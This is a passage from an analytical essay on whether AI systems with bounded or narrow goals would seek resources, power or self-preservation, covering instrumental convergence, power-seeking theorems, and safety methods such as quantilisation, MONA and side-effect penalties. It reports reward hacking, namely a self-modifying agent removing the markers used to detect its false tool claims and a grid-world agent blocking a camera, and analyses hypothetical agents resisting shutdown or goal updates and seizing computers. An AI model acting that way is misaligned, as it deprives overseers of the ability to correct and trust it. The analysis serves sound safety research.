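David Weinbaum, who writes as Weaver, uses "open-ended intelligence" in a different sense. In *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, the AI researcher Goertzel describes such a system as one that maintains itself as a distinct individual and also transforms itself into something beyond what it currently is, in unpredictable conditions and with limited resources. He calls these two aims individuation and self-transcendence, and thinks the system's other goals usually serve one of them. An observer can often say afterwards what such a system was pursuing, but generally cannot predict what it will pursue once it has transformed itself.

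Goertzel contrasts this with maximising a fixed reward, where the goal is separate from the system that pursues it. He thinks this separation makes a superintelligent paperclip maximiser seem possible. An open-ended intelligence would not cover the universe in paperclips, because it would destroy itself in the process. He does not claim that a paperclip maximiser is impossible, but he would call it a runaway physical process, like an atom bomb, rather than a general intelligence.

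This changes what counts as intelligence more than it changes what could happen, since people would have as much reason to fear the bomb whatever it is called. On Weaver's account, a system tries to survive by definition, whereas a system that is open-ended in Hughes and colleagues' sense need not. Weaver and Goertzel's version is much closer to the drives that Boudry and Friederich ascribe to feral animals, and a developer who wanted a system with limited effects would have good reason not to build that kind.

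### Programs that search for better programs

Some recent AI systems combine language models with evolutionary search. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to computer programs. An automatic test scores each result, and the system keeps a varied collection of good programs to build on. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method for this general case, which dated from 1969. It also made part of the software for training Gemini run 23% faster, which shortened the training by about 1%. People chose these problems and supplied the tests.

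The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang et al., 2025) is a coding agent that applies a similar search to itself, rewriting its own code while the underlying language model stays the same. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and sometimes returns to a weaker one, because a poor design may lead to a better one later. Over 80 rounds, its score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. It did worse when the researchers removed either the archive or self-modification. In another experiment, they scored the agent on how rarely it falsely claimed to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false claims, without solving the problem.

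*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) narrows the goal further. Yuksekgonul and colleagues keep training a language model while it works on a single hard problem, and they care only about the best answer it finds, not whether it improves at anything else. They report better results than earlier methods on problems in mathematics, computer engineering and biology. So a search aimed only at raising one score can be highly inventive, at least when it starts from a model that already has a great deal of knowledge.

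### Breadth of goal, richness of environment and competition

None of these agents began with a broad final goal. The hide-and-seek players had at most the goal of hiding or finding someone, the XLand agents received a new goal in every game, and the search systems tried to improve a score. Of the things that make an agent capable, a broad goal therefore seems the least necessary. Training tasks may give an agent broader goals, as Ngo suggests, but those goals would then be a result of its training and not the source of its abilities.

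Competition and the environment are harder to rank, but comparing AlphaZero with the hide-and-seek agents helps. Both learned by playing an enormous number of games against opponents that improved at the same rate. AlphaZero learned only to play board games, while the hide-and-seek agents learned to build shelters and use ramps. The main difference was that the hide-and-seek environment contained things to build with. Competition supplies a steady series of problems at the right level, but the environment determines what an agent can learn by solving them. XLand's training system and AlphaEvolve's automatic tests also suggest that developers can supply suitable problems without competition between agents.

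Language models are the most important case, because they are more general than any of the game-playing agents. Throughout their first and longest stage of training, they have the same objective, which is to predict text. This fits the claim in *Reward Is Enough* that a simple objective can lead to many abilities, although that paper is about reinforcement learning. The objective stays the same while the text varies. One could also describe each passage as a different task, in which case the model has practised more tasks than any agent in XLand. Under either description, the variety comes from the data rather than the scope of the objective.

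Human competition and cooperation affect a model only through that text, so it can benefit from them without having a rival of its own. Social life therefore played a large part in producing the knowledge but plays a much smaller part in how a particular system acquires it.

On this evidence, a rich environment matters most for capability, and a wide range of tasks matters nearly as much if what an agent learns is to transfer to new tasks. Competition helps mainly by generating those tasks, and can do little in a poor environment. This ranking is tentative because the experiments differed in scale, learning method and starting knowledge. A proper test would train identical agents in the same world for the same time, vary only the number of goals or only the presence of rivals, and then give all the agents the same unfamiliar tasks.

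## Which final goals give a reason to seek resources and power

An agent with a modest goal may know enough about the world to see that money, computers or more time would help. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that unless its makers take special care, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and collect resources whatever this does to other people. He described such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Clark 2026, *The Veto Variable*). On his account, nobody has to program these drives in, because they come from pursuing any goal.

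Bostrom developed this idea into his instrumental convergence thesis, which covers five instrumental goals: continuing to exist, keeping the same final goals, and gaining more intelligence, better technology and more resources. He accepts that some agents may not want all five. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Intelligence can also become less useful over time, as with the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain after attaching itself to a rock for life.

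This kind of argument is older than the debate about AI. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, compares it with the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things a rational person would want whatever else they valued. Rawls used the idea to argue for principles of justice, and Bostrom uses a similar one to argue that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might be dangerous.

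### Helping, having a reason and acting

The thesis combines three claims that could be true or false separately:

1. Power would help with a wide range of final goals.
2. An agent with one of those goals has a reason to seek power.
3. The agent will in fact seek power.

Power can be useful to have without being worth seeking. Gallow uses two examples in *Instrumental Divergence*. In the first, a robot's only goal is to bring its owner some milk from the shop as soon as possible. A fleet of vans might help if the robot already had one, but acquiring a fleet would only delay the milk. In the second, being a billionaire might help Gallow with his own aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail.

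Some people reply that gaining power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say how large the drawbacks are for an agent without knowing its desires. This is right in general, but one drawback is easier to predict because it applies whatever the agent wants: time and effort spent gathering resources can't be used for anything else. A more capable agent would need less of both.

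An agent can also have a reason to seek resources or power and not act on it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He criticises Bostrom for moving straight from the claim that certain things would help agents to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. He adds that arguments that humans face extinction or permanent subjection need the much stronger claim that agents will seek power to a catastrophic degree.

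One can doubt that a system would remain limited in its effects without accepting that stronger claim. An AI system that took over a few thousand computers to finish a calculation would have gone well beyond its task, even if it did not seek to rule people.

### A theorem about power

The best-known attempt to prove something about power-seeking is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Turner, Smith, Shah, Critch and Tadepalli. It treats the world as a finite set of states between which an agent moves, collecting a reward in each. As Thorstad restates their definition, the power that an agent has in state s is

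Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ].

- R(s) is the reward for being in state s.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay.
- V\*(s) is the greatest total reward, after discounting, that the agent could collect from s onwards.
- E is the average over all the goals that the agent might have, weighted by how likely each is.

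Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. Suppose an agent can move to any one of three rooms and stay there permanently, and the value of each room is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The highest of three such numbers is 3/4 on average, so the agent's power is 3/4. If it were stuck in a single room, its power would be 1/2. Power in this sense is the ability to do well at whatever goal the agent turns out to have, and it need not involve controlling anyone.

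Turner and his co-authors use symmetry to compare two options without knowing the agent's goal. Suppose one option is shutdown, which leads to a single permanent state, and the other is a room with three states, in any of which the agent could stay. If we swap the labels of shutdown and one state in the room, the room offers everything that shutdown used to offer, plus two more possibilities. They prove that when one option contains a relabelled copy of another in this way, it gives at least as much power for most reward functions. Choosing it also tends to be optimal, provided that the agent can't reach the states involved by a third route.

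Here, "most reward functions" favour an option if, for any set of values, at least as many ways of assigning those values to the states favour it as favour the alternative. For example, there are 24 ways to assign the values 9, 6, 4 and 1 to the four final states. The 9 ends up in the room in 18 of them and on shutdown in 6, so a patient agent would prefer the room three times as often. Every assignment counts equally, whether or not anyone would build an agent with those values.

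### Shutting down or staying on

The effect of time is easier to see in a smaller model. Suppose an agent can either shut down now, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three other outcomes one step later. The values of the four outcomes are independent, and each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The agent receives an outcome's value once, when it reaches that outcome, and each step of delay multiplies the value by g.

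Staying on is better if g times the best of the three later values is greater than the value of shutdown. Because the value of shutdown is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that it is below any given number in that range is the number itself. The best of the three later values is 3/4 on average, so the probability that staying on is optimal is

g × 3/4 = 0.75g.

A perfectly patient agent, with g = 1, therefore stays on in three cases out of four. The probability of staying on falls to 67.5% at g = 0.9, 50% at g = 2/3 and 30% at g = 0.4. With n outcomes to choose from later, the probability is g × n/(n + 1), so more options raise it but it always stays below g. An agent that halves the value of everything for each step of delay will therefore shut down more often than not, even if staying on would give it a million choices. If a deadline made everything after the first step worthless,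 g would in effect be 0 and the agent would always shut down.

The theorem holds for every discount factor, but only when one option contains an exact relabelled copy of the other. This small case doesn't meet that condition, because shutdown gives its reward one step earlier than anything else. Without discounting, the timing no longer matters and the advantage of having more options returns. Thorstad points out in a footnote that Turner and his co-authors base their claim about shutdown on a version of the result without discounting. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that agents with a discount factor close to 1 would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

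### Goals that cannot tell the outcomes apart

Now suppose that the agent cares only about the position on one chessboard, and that none of the four outcomes changes that position. The agent has a million dollars in one of the later outcomes, a new computer in another, and a large garden in the third, but it values all four outcomes equally. Having three outcomes to choose from is no better than having one, so a patient agent has no reason to stay on.

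The earlier calculation missed this possibility because independent random values almost never tie. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) rules out a related case by assuming that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes, since an agent that was would have no goals. That assumption is reasonable for agents in general, but the chess agent does have a goal. It is indifferent only between the outcomes available to it, and a narrow goal will produce many more such ties than a goal that concerns the whole world.

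The probability that the agent stays on depends on how many differences between outcomes matter to its goal. Suppose shutdown leaves one position on the board, two of the three later outcomes leave a second, and the other leaves a third. If the agent values the three positions at random, it effectively has two later options instead of three, and the probability of staying on falls from 0.75g to about 0.67g. Off-board events could also matter indirectly. If the agent needed the new computer to find a winning move, the outcomes would no longer be equally good, even though its goal still concerned only the board.

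Thorstad raises a similar difficulty by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent can do things such as count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the rest of the world offers, so the theorem now implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the small model, suppose that entering Dreamland leads, one step later, to a choice of nine dreams. Nine of the twelve delayed outcomes are then dreams, so the agent now prefers to enter Dreamland in three cases out of four.

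Accepting this result would mean that dangerous agents are easy to make harmless. It seems much better to reply that a clever agent would regard all the dreams as much the same, but this means admitting that counting states is not enough. Part of the original argument still holds, because energy, matter and time make a difference to many goals, while very few depend on which dream the agent has. But this is an assumption about what agents want, so the theorem no longer shows that they would seek power whatever their goals were.

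### Gallow's random desires

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence might have desires picked at random from all possible desires, and asks what it would probably do. For any two actions with different expected results, infinitely many desires would favour each over the other. He therefore looks for biases, meaning actions the agent is more likely to choose than if it picked blindly. With four options, a bias towards one requires only that its probability be above one in four, so the agent may still usually choose something else.

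He finds three biases of this kind: towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds none towards survival, greater intelligence, new technology or resources.

This is consistent with the patient agent staying on in three cases out of four, as we can see by counting complete plans. One plan is to shut down, and the other three are to stay on and then take the first, second or third outcome. Each plan is best in a quarter of cases, so none has an advantage, but three of the four begin by staying on. If staying on led to only one outcome, a patient agent would be equally likely to stay on or shut down. The agent is therefore biased towards keeping its options open, as Gallow says, and towards survival only if surviving brings more options.

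The weakest part of his method is the random sampling of desires. Desires sampled this way would usually give quite different values to two worlds that differed only in the position of one pebble. Ordinary goals instead group worlds by some feature, such as how much milk has arrived or how many theorems have been proved. Extra time or energy often makes it possible to increase such a feature, which is why Omohundro's examples seem plausible even though random desires don't support them.

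Clark gives another reply that does not rely on random desires. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down before it has finished makes success less likely. This follows from the goal itself, whatever other goals are possible. Clark concedes that the argument shows only the direction of the incentive, not its strength, so it does not predict what an agent will do. The argument also applies only to goals that need the agent to keep operating, and far from all goals do.

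### Resources rather than what?

Sharadin accepts that agents have instrumental reasons to do whatever promotes their goals. He asks what "promotes" means, since Bostrom's argument requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this leaves open what the likelihood should be compared with.

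One suggestion is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable than it was just before the action. Sharadin tests this on Artie, an academic who wants tenure. If Artie publishes regularly, his chance of tenure is 95%. If he publishes only now and then, it is 75%, and if he never publishes, it is 0.1%. Because Artie will very probably publish regularly, his chance of tenure before he decides is already about 91%. On this view, publishing now and then would set back his goal, even though it would give him a far better chance than never publishing. Sharadin finds similar problems with comparing an action to doing nothing, or to whatever the agent would otherwise have done.

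Sharadin's solution is to always name the alternative that an action is compared with. Publishing now and then promotes getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. The claim that gathering resources promotes almost any goal is then incomplete, because it leaves out the alternative. For the milk robot, buying a dairy might be better than sitting in a cupboard, but it would be much worse than going to the shop. Sharadin concludes that this account of promotion undermines the case for dangerous convergence.

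Sharadin's point refutes the idea that gathering resources helps in some absolute sense. But agents choose between particular options, and a defender of Bostrom can specify which ones are being compared. For nearly every goal that takes a year, continuing to work promotes the goal better than shutting down on the first day. It is much harder to show that taking over a data centre is better than renting one, because the agent risks getting caught. Sharadin's point is therefore most useful against arguments that compare seizing power only with doing nothing, when an agent could also ask for help, trade or do the job with what it has.

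### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

The finality argument says that an agent will try to keep its final goals. Totschnig's objection is one challenge to it, and Southan, Ward and Semler raise another in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its final goals. Someone who wants to run a marathon and refuses to train is failing to take the means to her own end. If she stops wanting to run it, she isn't failing in that way, because she no longer has the end. Nor had she failed before she gave it up, so there is no time at which abandoning the goal counts as this kind of failure.

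This works well for an agent that loses interest, but it is less convincing for one that foresees the change and can prevent it. Suppose an AI system wants to prove theorems, and its developers offer it an update that would make it want to write poems instead. The system expects to prove a thousand more theorems if it refuses and none if it accepts. It still wants theorems when it compares these outcomes, so it will refuse if it chooses the action with the best expected results. It doesn't need a separate rule that rational agents must keep their goals. Gallow's bias towards keeping one's desires also favours refusing.

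The update would matter much less if the developers planned to install it the morning after the system's goal ended. Bostrom also allows that an agent might change its goals on purpose, for example to persuade partners that it will keep a bargain. He compares this with people who decide to have a child, expecting to come to care about the child for its own sake. The timing problem concerns only the preservation of goals. A system with no reason to resist a change to its goals next year could still have a reason to acquire more computers today.

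### When one position gives more power than another

Tarsney defends a modest version of the thesis. He describes a choice as a tree whose branches end in outcomes, some of which depend on chance. He defines an agent's power at any point in the tree as the range of probabilities it can give to those outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximises expected value and that, before we know its goals, every outcome is equally likely to be one it likes.

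If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the larger one, provided it tosses a coin when the two are equally good. If the larger position improves on the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney thinks survival usually fits this pattern, because an agent that stays alive can do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had died. Free information fits it too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns.

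However, an agent is not always more likely to choose the path with more options. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome A, a 1/3 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, one of which is the upper path's lottery with the chances of A and B swapped. Both lotteries give the same chance of C as going up, and a higher chance of B. An agent therefore goes up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A. If either preference is equally likely, the agent is as likely to go up as down.

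Real choices usually involve trade-offs, which may make it impossible to say which position is more powerful. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, which leaves a 1/3 chance of each of the others. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves a 1/6 chance of each of the others. An easily pleased agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, expects a value of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

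A developer may know more about an agent than this result assumes. Someone who has watched an agent trained to avoid accidents can guess that it would seek the power to rule out bad outcomes. That guess helps predict the agent's behaviour, but it relies on information about the agent's purpose, which the original thesis was supposed to make unnecessary.

Tarsney makes an exception for nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. No position could be much better for an agent with preferences, so most agents would find it tempting unless they already expected a very good result or would have to give up a great deal to try. He thinks the thesis may predict rather little in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope to gain very much.

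Having more power also doesn't always leave others with less. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each is happy to accept anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Power leads to conflict when agents want different things and are unwilling to give way.

### From a reason to an action

Thorstad accepts that power is often useful but doubts that agents will pursue it. He thinks we can learn little about an agent from the fact that most shuffled versions of its values favour survival, because the agent acts on the values it has. He gives the example of his own preference for helping an old lady across the street over robbing her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, most of the possible orderings would make him a criminal. This does not make him more likely to attack her, because his values came from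 his upbringing, not from shuffling.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related objection to theorems that assume nothing about an agent's designers. He argues that these theorems show only that designers need to use some judgement, while people want to know what will happen when designers use it. He also objects that the theorems describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't.

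Krakovna and Kramar's 2023 paper gives a partial answer by considering only goals that fit an agent's training. Clark reports their conclusion that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is closer to what Thorstad asks for, because training rules out many of the shuffled goals. But the conclusion comes from a mathematical argument about the remaining goals, not an experiment, and it could be different if training made some of those goals much more likely than others.

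Thorstad also offers some evidence that trained systems have better values than the theorems assume. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and said that it would not cause unnecessary harm. The model could therefore recognise an objection that a crude maximiser would ignore. But its answer is weak evidence about what such a system would do if it had laboratories and a deadline because, as Dung argued, a system can understand ethics without being motivated by it.

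The bank robbery example counts against the idea that narrow goals keep a system limited. Thorstad doesn't rob the bank because he has many other goals, several of which concern other people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that nation states may seek power without destroying every competitor because they give at least a little weight to the welfare of foreigners. A system with only one narrow final goal would have no such goals to weigh against the benefits of a robbery. It might still hold back to avoid getting caught, but only while there was a risk of that.

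A narrow goal gives an agent fewer uses for power, but also fewer reasons to object to how it gets power. Sharadin suspects that reasons to acquire extreme resources are usually very weak, in which case even a slight scruple or inconvenience would outweigh them. For an agent with no scruples, only inconvenience could outweigh them.

### How far the purpose matters

A goal concerned with only one place can still give an AI system a reason to seek resources elsewhere. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use materials from other solar systems to build defences around the planet, and computers to work out how best to use the planet. If launching one self-copying probe were enough to start gathering these materials, even a small benefit might make it worthwhile. The goal's limited reach would remove this reason only if nothing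 outside the planet could affect what happened on it, much as the chess agent has no reason to act on the outside world only when nothing there affects the board.

Bostrom's example depends on technology that makes distant resources very easy to acquire. An agent without it may find that gathering more is not worth the effort, and an agent with strong rivals may find that they have already taken everything. So a goal with narrow reach may well give present-day systems no practical reason to gather much. This would be due as much to their circumstances as to the goal, and it could change if they became more capable.

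A short time horizon does more to limit an agent's reasons to seek resources and power. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes that the agent's goal extends some way into the future. If it doesn't, the agent has no use for resources that arrive later or for continuing to exist. But this protection depends on how quickly the agent can act. An hour is too short to build a factory but could be long enough to copy a program onto a thousand machines. And Russell's coffee robot has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off during the few minutes its errand takes.

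A firm deadline is also much safer than a gradual loss of interest in the future. Suppose an agent values everything half as much for each year of delay, and one unit of resources invested now produces three a year later. The return is worth 1.5 units today, so the investment is worthwhile. It will be just as worthwhile in a hundred years, because the discount reduces the value of the investment and the return by the same proportion. Bostrom uses this reasoning to argue that discounting would not make an expanding agent eventually stop. If each unit produced only 1.8, the return would be worth 0.9 and the agent would never begin.

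A goal without a stopping point always leaves something to gain, so more resources are useful as long as they arrive in time to affect the result. Once an agent has met a goal with a stopping point, that goal gives it no further reason to gather resources, unless the agent keeps trying to become more certain that it has succeeded. Until then, it may need a great many resources. For example, an agent trying to get one message to every phone on Earth within the hour might want control of every telephone network.

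The phrase "regardless of purpose" is therefore too strong. An agent has some reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown if its goal could still be better achieved, if the resources or continued operation would affect the things the goal concerns, and if they would do so soon enough to be useful. Most goals that are open-ended in every way meet these conditions, but so do many that are not. For example, an agent whose goal is to keep one jar sealed for a hundred years has reason throughout that time to guard the jar and to stay in operation so that it can.

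This is a serious problem for the premise that a system without an open-ended purpose has no goal that would lead it beyond its task. The premise is most plausible for goals that expire soon, and much less plausible for goals that concern only a small part of the world. Whether a system with a reason to seek resources and power would act on it depends on the downsides of acting and on what else the system cares about.

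## Whether a bounded task keeps behaviour bounded

A developer who is wary of open-ended goals might give an AI system a quota instead. Bostrom doubts this would be enough to limit its effects. In his 2012 paper, he imagines an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips and always takes the action with the best expected result. Once it has made them, it can check that all 32 meet the specification, then run more tests in case the first ones were faulty. Each round of tests is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing and acquiring resources for the tests unless it has something better to do. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of one chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the same example with ten paperclips. Bostrom calls the outcome infrastructure profusion, because most of the available resources end up in infrastructure that serves a trivial goal.

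*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) uses a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines that the broom runs a program that gets a score for a full cauldron and nothing extra for more water. The program picks the action with the highest expected score. If it assigns a 99.9% probability to the cauldron being full and has buckets to spare, it will use them to reduce the remaining 0.1% chance that the cauldron isn't full, because the cauldron might leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

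A broom told to fill a cauldron can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, even when the cauldron is full. An agent that maximises its chance of success can therefore keep acting endlessly, even if its goal has a stopping point. Soares adds that a system with a bounded overall task may contain parts with open-ended objectives, such as a process that keeps trying to improve how the system uses its memory.

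### What one more check is worth

Suppose success is worth 1 to an agent, failure is worth 0, and the agent is 99% certain that it has succeeded. Each check cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth, because the agent repairs any fault it finds. The first check raises the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of 0.009. The second adds 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the agent never has a reason to stop if checking carries no penalty.

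Now suppose that each check carries a penalty of 0.001. The first is still worthwhile, since it gains 0.009. The second would gain only 0.0009, so the agent stops after one. If the penalty were a thousand times smaller, the agent would still stop after four checks.

This limits the agent only if its own scoring counts the downsides of further action. If Mickey's program leaves out the state of the floor, flooding the workshop doesn't lower the broom's score. The size of a check also matters more than the number of checks. An agent that could take over a thousand computers with very little effort might do so for its first check, and then stop.

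Drastic checks can also backfire because people might retaliate, as Zador said about Russell's coffee robot. If the agent's remaining doubt is one in a million, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that people would destroy the paperclips outweighs anything it could gain by seizing a data centre for more checks. The risk of retaliation is a stronger deterrent when the goal repeats, such as making ten million paperclips every year, because a conflict this year could stop production next year. It is a weaker deterrent when the goal is a single batch that nobody would bother to destroy.

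A deadline limits behaviour more reliably than a quota. If the goal is for the cauldron to be full at noon, nothing the broom does after noon can affect the result. Gallow's milk robot has no such deadline, so after it returns, it could keep checking that the carton really contains milk.

People might also try to end the task themselves. Soares considers giving the broom a suspend button that changes its goal from filling the cauldron to being suspended. The broom might then build a second broom to fill the cauldron while the first stood still. It would also have a reason to press the button or to stop anyone from pressing it, depending on which goal was easier to achieve. Adjusting the scores so that the broom expects the same score from either goal removes this reason. But the broom then acts as if nobody will ever press the button, and would accept a software update that deleted the button.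 In 2017, Soares knew of no method that avoided all these problems.

### Accepting a result that is good enough

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any outcome that meets a set standard instead of seeking the best one. A satisficing broom might accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of filling the cauldron. If a plan to fetch three buckets of water meets that standard, the broom has no reason to look for a better one.

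But the standard rules out only unreliable plans, not drastic ones. Flooding the workshop also gives at least a 99% chance of a full cauldron, so the satisficer would accept it too. Which plan it chooses depends on how it searches. A program that tries simple plans first will probably find the three buckets, while one that searches in random order might not. A very high standard, such as 99.9999%, could also rule out every simple plan and leave only extreme ones.

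Another objection is the slogan "satisficers want to become maximisers", on which *Tools want to become agents* models its argument about tools. If a satisficer can turn itself into a maximiser, or build one, doing so may be an easy way to meet its standard. "Want" is too strong, because the satisficer has no reason to prefer this plan to the three buckets, but it has no reason to avoid the plan either. For the same reason, we can't tell which ways of reaching an answer chatbots would accept just by observing that they stop when the answer seems good enough.

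### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

Quantilisation limits how unusual an agent's choice can be. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed it as a safer alternative to maximising. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts with a list of ordinary actions, such as those a careful human trader might take, and how likely each one is. It ranks them by expected score and keeps the best fraction, q. It then chooses at random from that fraction, with the same relative probabilities as before. If q is 0.1, the actions in the best tenth each become ten times as likely, and the rest are ruled out.

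Because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 would cause a crash. With q = 0.1, the chance of a crash is at most one in 1,000, and it is that high only if every action that causes a crash is in the best tenth. A maximiser has no such limit, because it will certainly cause a crash if the action with the highest expected score causes one.

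*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. Suppose ten states display a reward of at least 0.9, but one has a faulty sensor and its true reward is 0. An agent that goes to the state with the highest displayed reward may end up in the faulty one and get nothing, while an agent that chooses one of the ten at random can expect a true reward of at least 0.9 × 9/10 = 0.81. The guarantee is much weaker if the agent has to spend most of its time travelling between good states.

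Quantilisation is the most precise of these limits, but it depends heavily on the list of ordinary actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where people would get a list they can trust and how they would estimate the harm it already involves. It also warns that lowering q will seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the trading example, reducing q to one in 10,000 would remove the guarantee, because the best fraction might then consist only of actions that cause a crash. A quantiliser also has no special reason to make its successors quantilise.

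The limit applies only to a single choice, so if an agent makes ten choices in a row with q = 1/2 for each, a particular sequence of actions could become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as it was. Developers can avoid this by applying the method once to whole plans, but they then need a trustworthy list of whole plans. The method also restricts what the agent can achieve. If only one human attempt in a billion would produce a working fusion reactor, a quantiliser could produce one reliably only if q were about one in a billion, which would make the guarantee almost worthless.

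Choosing at random does not by itself prevent power-seeking. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the power theorems to several decision rules, including quantilisation from a list on which every option is equally likely. A list based on human behaviour would be different because people rarely try to seize power, so a quantiliser's safety comes mostly from imitating them.

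### Short horizons and penalties for side effects

Developers can also train an agent to consider only the near future. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a version of this in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In one experiment, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent got a reward for every box. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in others.

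MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful it looks to an overseer when the agent takes it, so later rewards do not strengthen earlier steps. Blocking the camera earns neither immediate reward nor approval, so the agent does not learn to do it. The agent can still learn a long plan, because the overseer can approve of a step that will be useful later.

This is a good result for a quota of one box, but the method prevents the agent from learning any step whose value the overseer cannot recognise, even if the step is harmless and brilliant. The agent will also learn harmful steps if the overseer mistakenly approves of them. Carlsmith's doubts about training apply here too, because a model could behave as if it had a short horizon while caring about what happens later.

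A side-effect penalty limits an agent by lowering its score for changes to the world that the task does not require. Its effect depends heavily on its weight. Suppose a full cauldron is worth 1, carrying three buckets has a side effect of 0.1, and flooding the workshop has a side effect of 5. If the penalty equals the side effect, the broom will carry the buckets. If the penalty is 20 times as large, even carrying buckets loses 2, so the broom will do nothing. If it is only a ten-thousandth as large, the penalty for flooding is just 0.00049 more than for carrying buckets, and the broom will flood the workshop to raise its probability of success by 0.0009.

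Deciding what counts as a side effect is harder than choosing the weight. An obvious method is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a problem with this method using a robot that gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so after collecting its reward, the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

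Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. Taking over a data centre would greatly increase that ability, so the agent would be penalised even if nobody had thought to forbid the takeover. Turner found that this made agents more cautious in small simulated worlds. But a penalty on what the agent itself can do might not cover what a helper it builds can do.

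### General ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubts that anyone needs a single agent with a broad goal. In his Comprehensive AI Services model, many separate systems each do a bounded task with limited time and resources, and together they can do anything a general agent could. One service develops new services, so the collection can take on new kinds of work without any system having a broad goal.

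Drexler uses engineering design as an example. One system discusses with a client what to build, and another turns the resulting description into technical specifications. Others propose designs, test them in simulation and score the results. People then decide what to build. None of these systems has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

Drexler gives a similar answer to a scenario by Soares, in which a superintelligence assigned to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps people for experiments. Drexler replies that cancer research consists of many tasks, such as modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals and treating patients. Different systems could do them, and people would still oversee the clinical work because the law and research institutions require it. He sees no obvious advantage in giving the whole job to one agent.

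Drexler also argues that stronger optimisation does not always make a system more dangerous. Just as a car built for racing cannot carry a busload of passengers, a translation system optimised for speed and economy will have no spare capacity for planning to take over the world. He acknowledges that this argument requires the system's objective to penalise resource use and unwanted effects.

The subject of a task limits a system much less than constraints on time and computing power do. Drexler accepts that even a chess player could use enormous resources, but contrasts it with Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence in front of it. However, the best possible translation of a sentence could also use unlimited computing power. The translator is safe because it has to deliver an adequate answer quickly and with little computing power.

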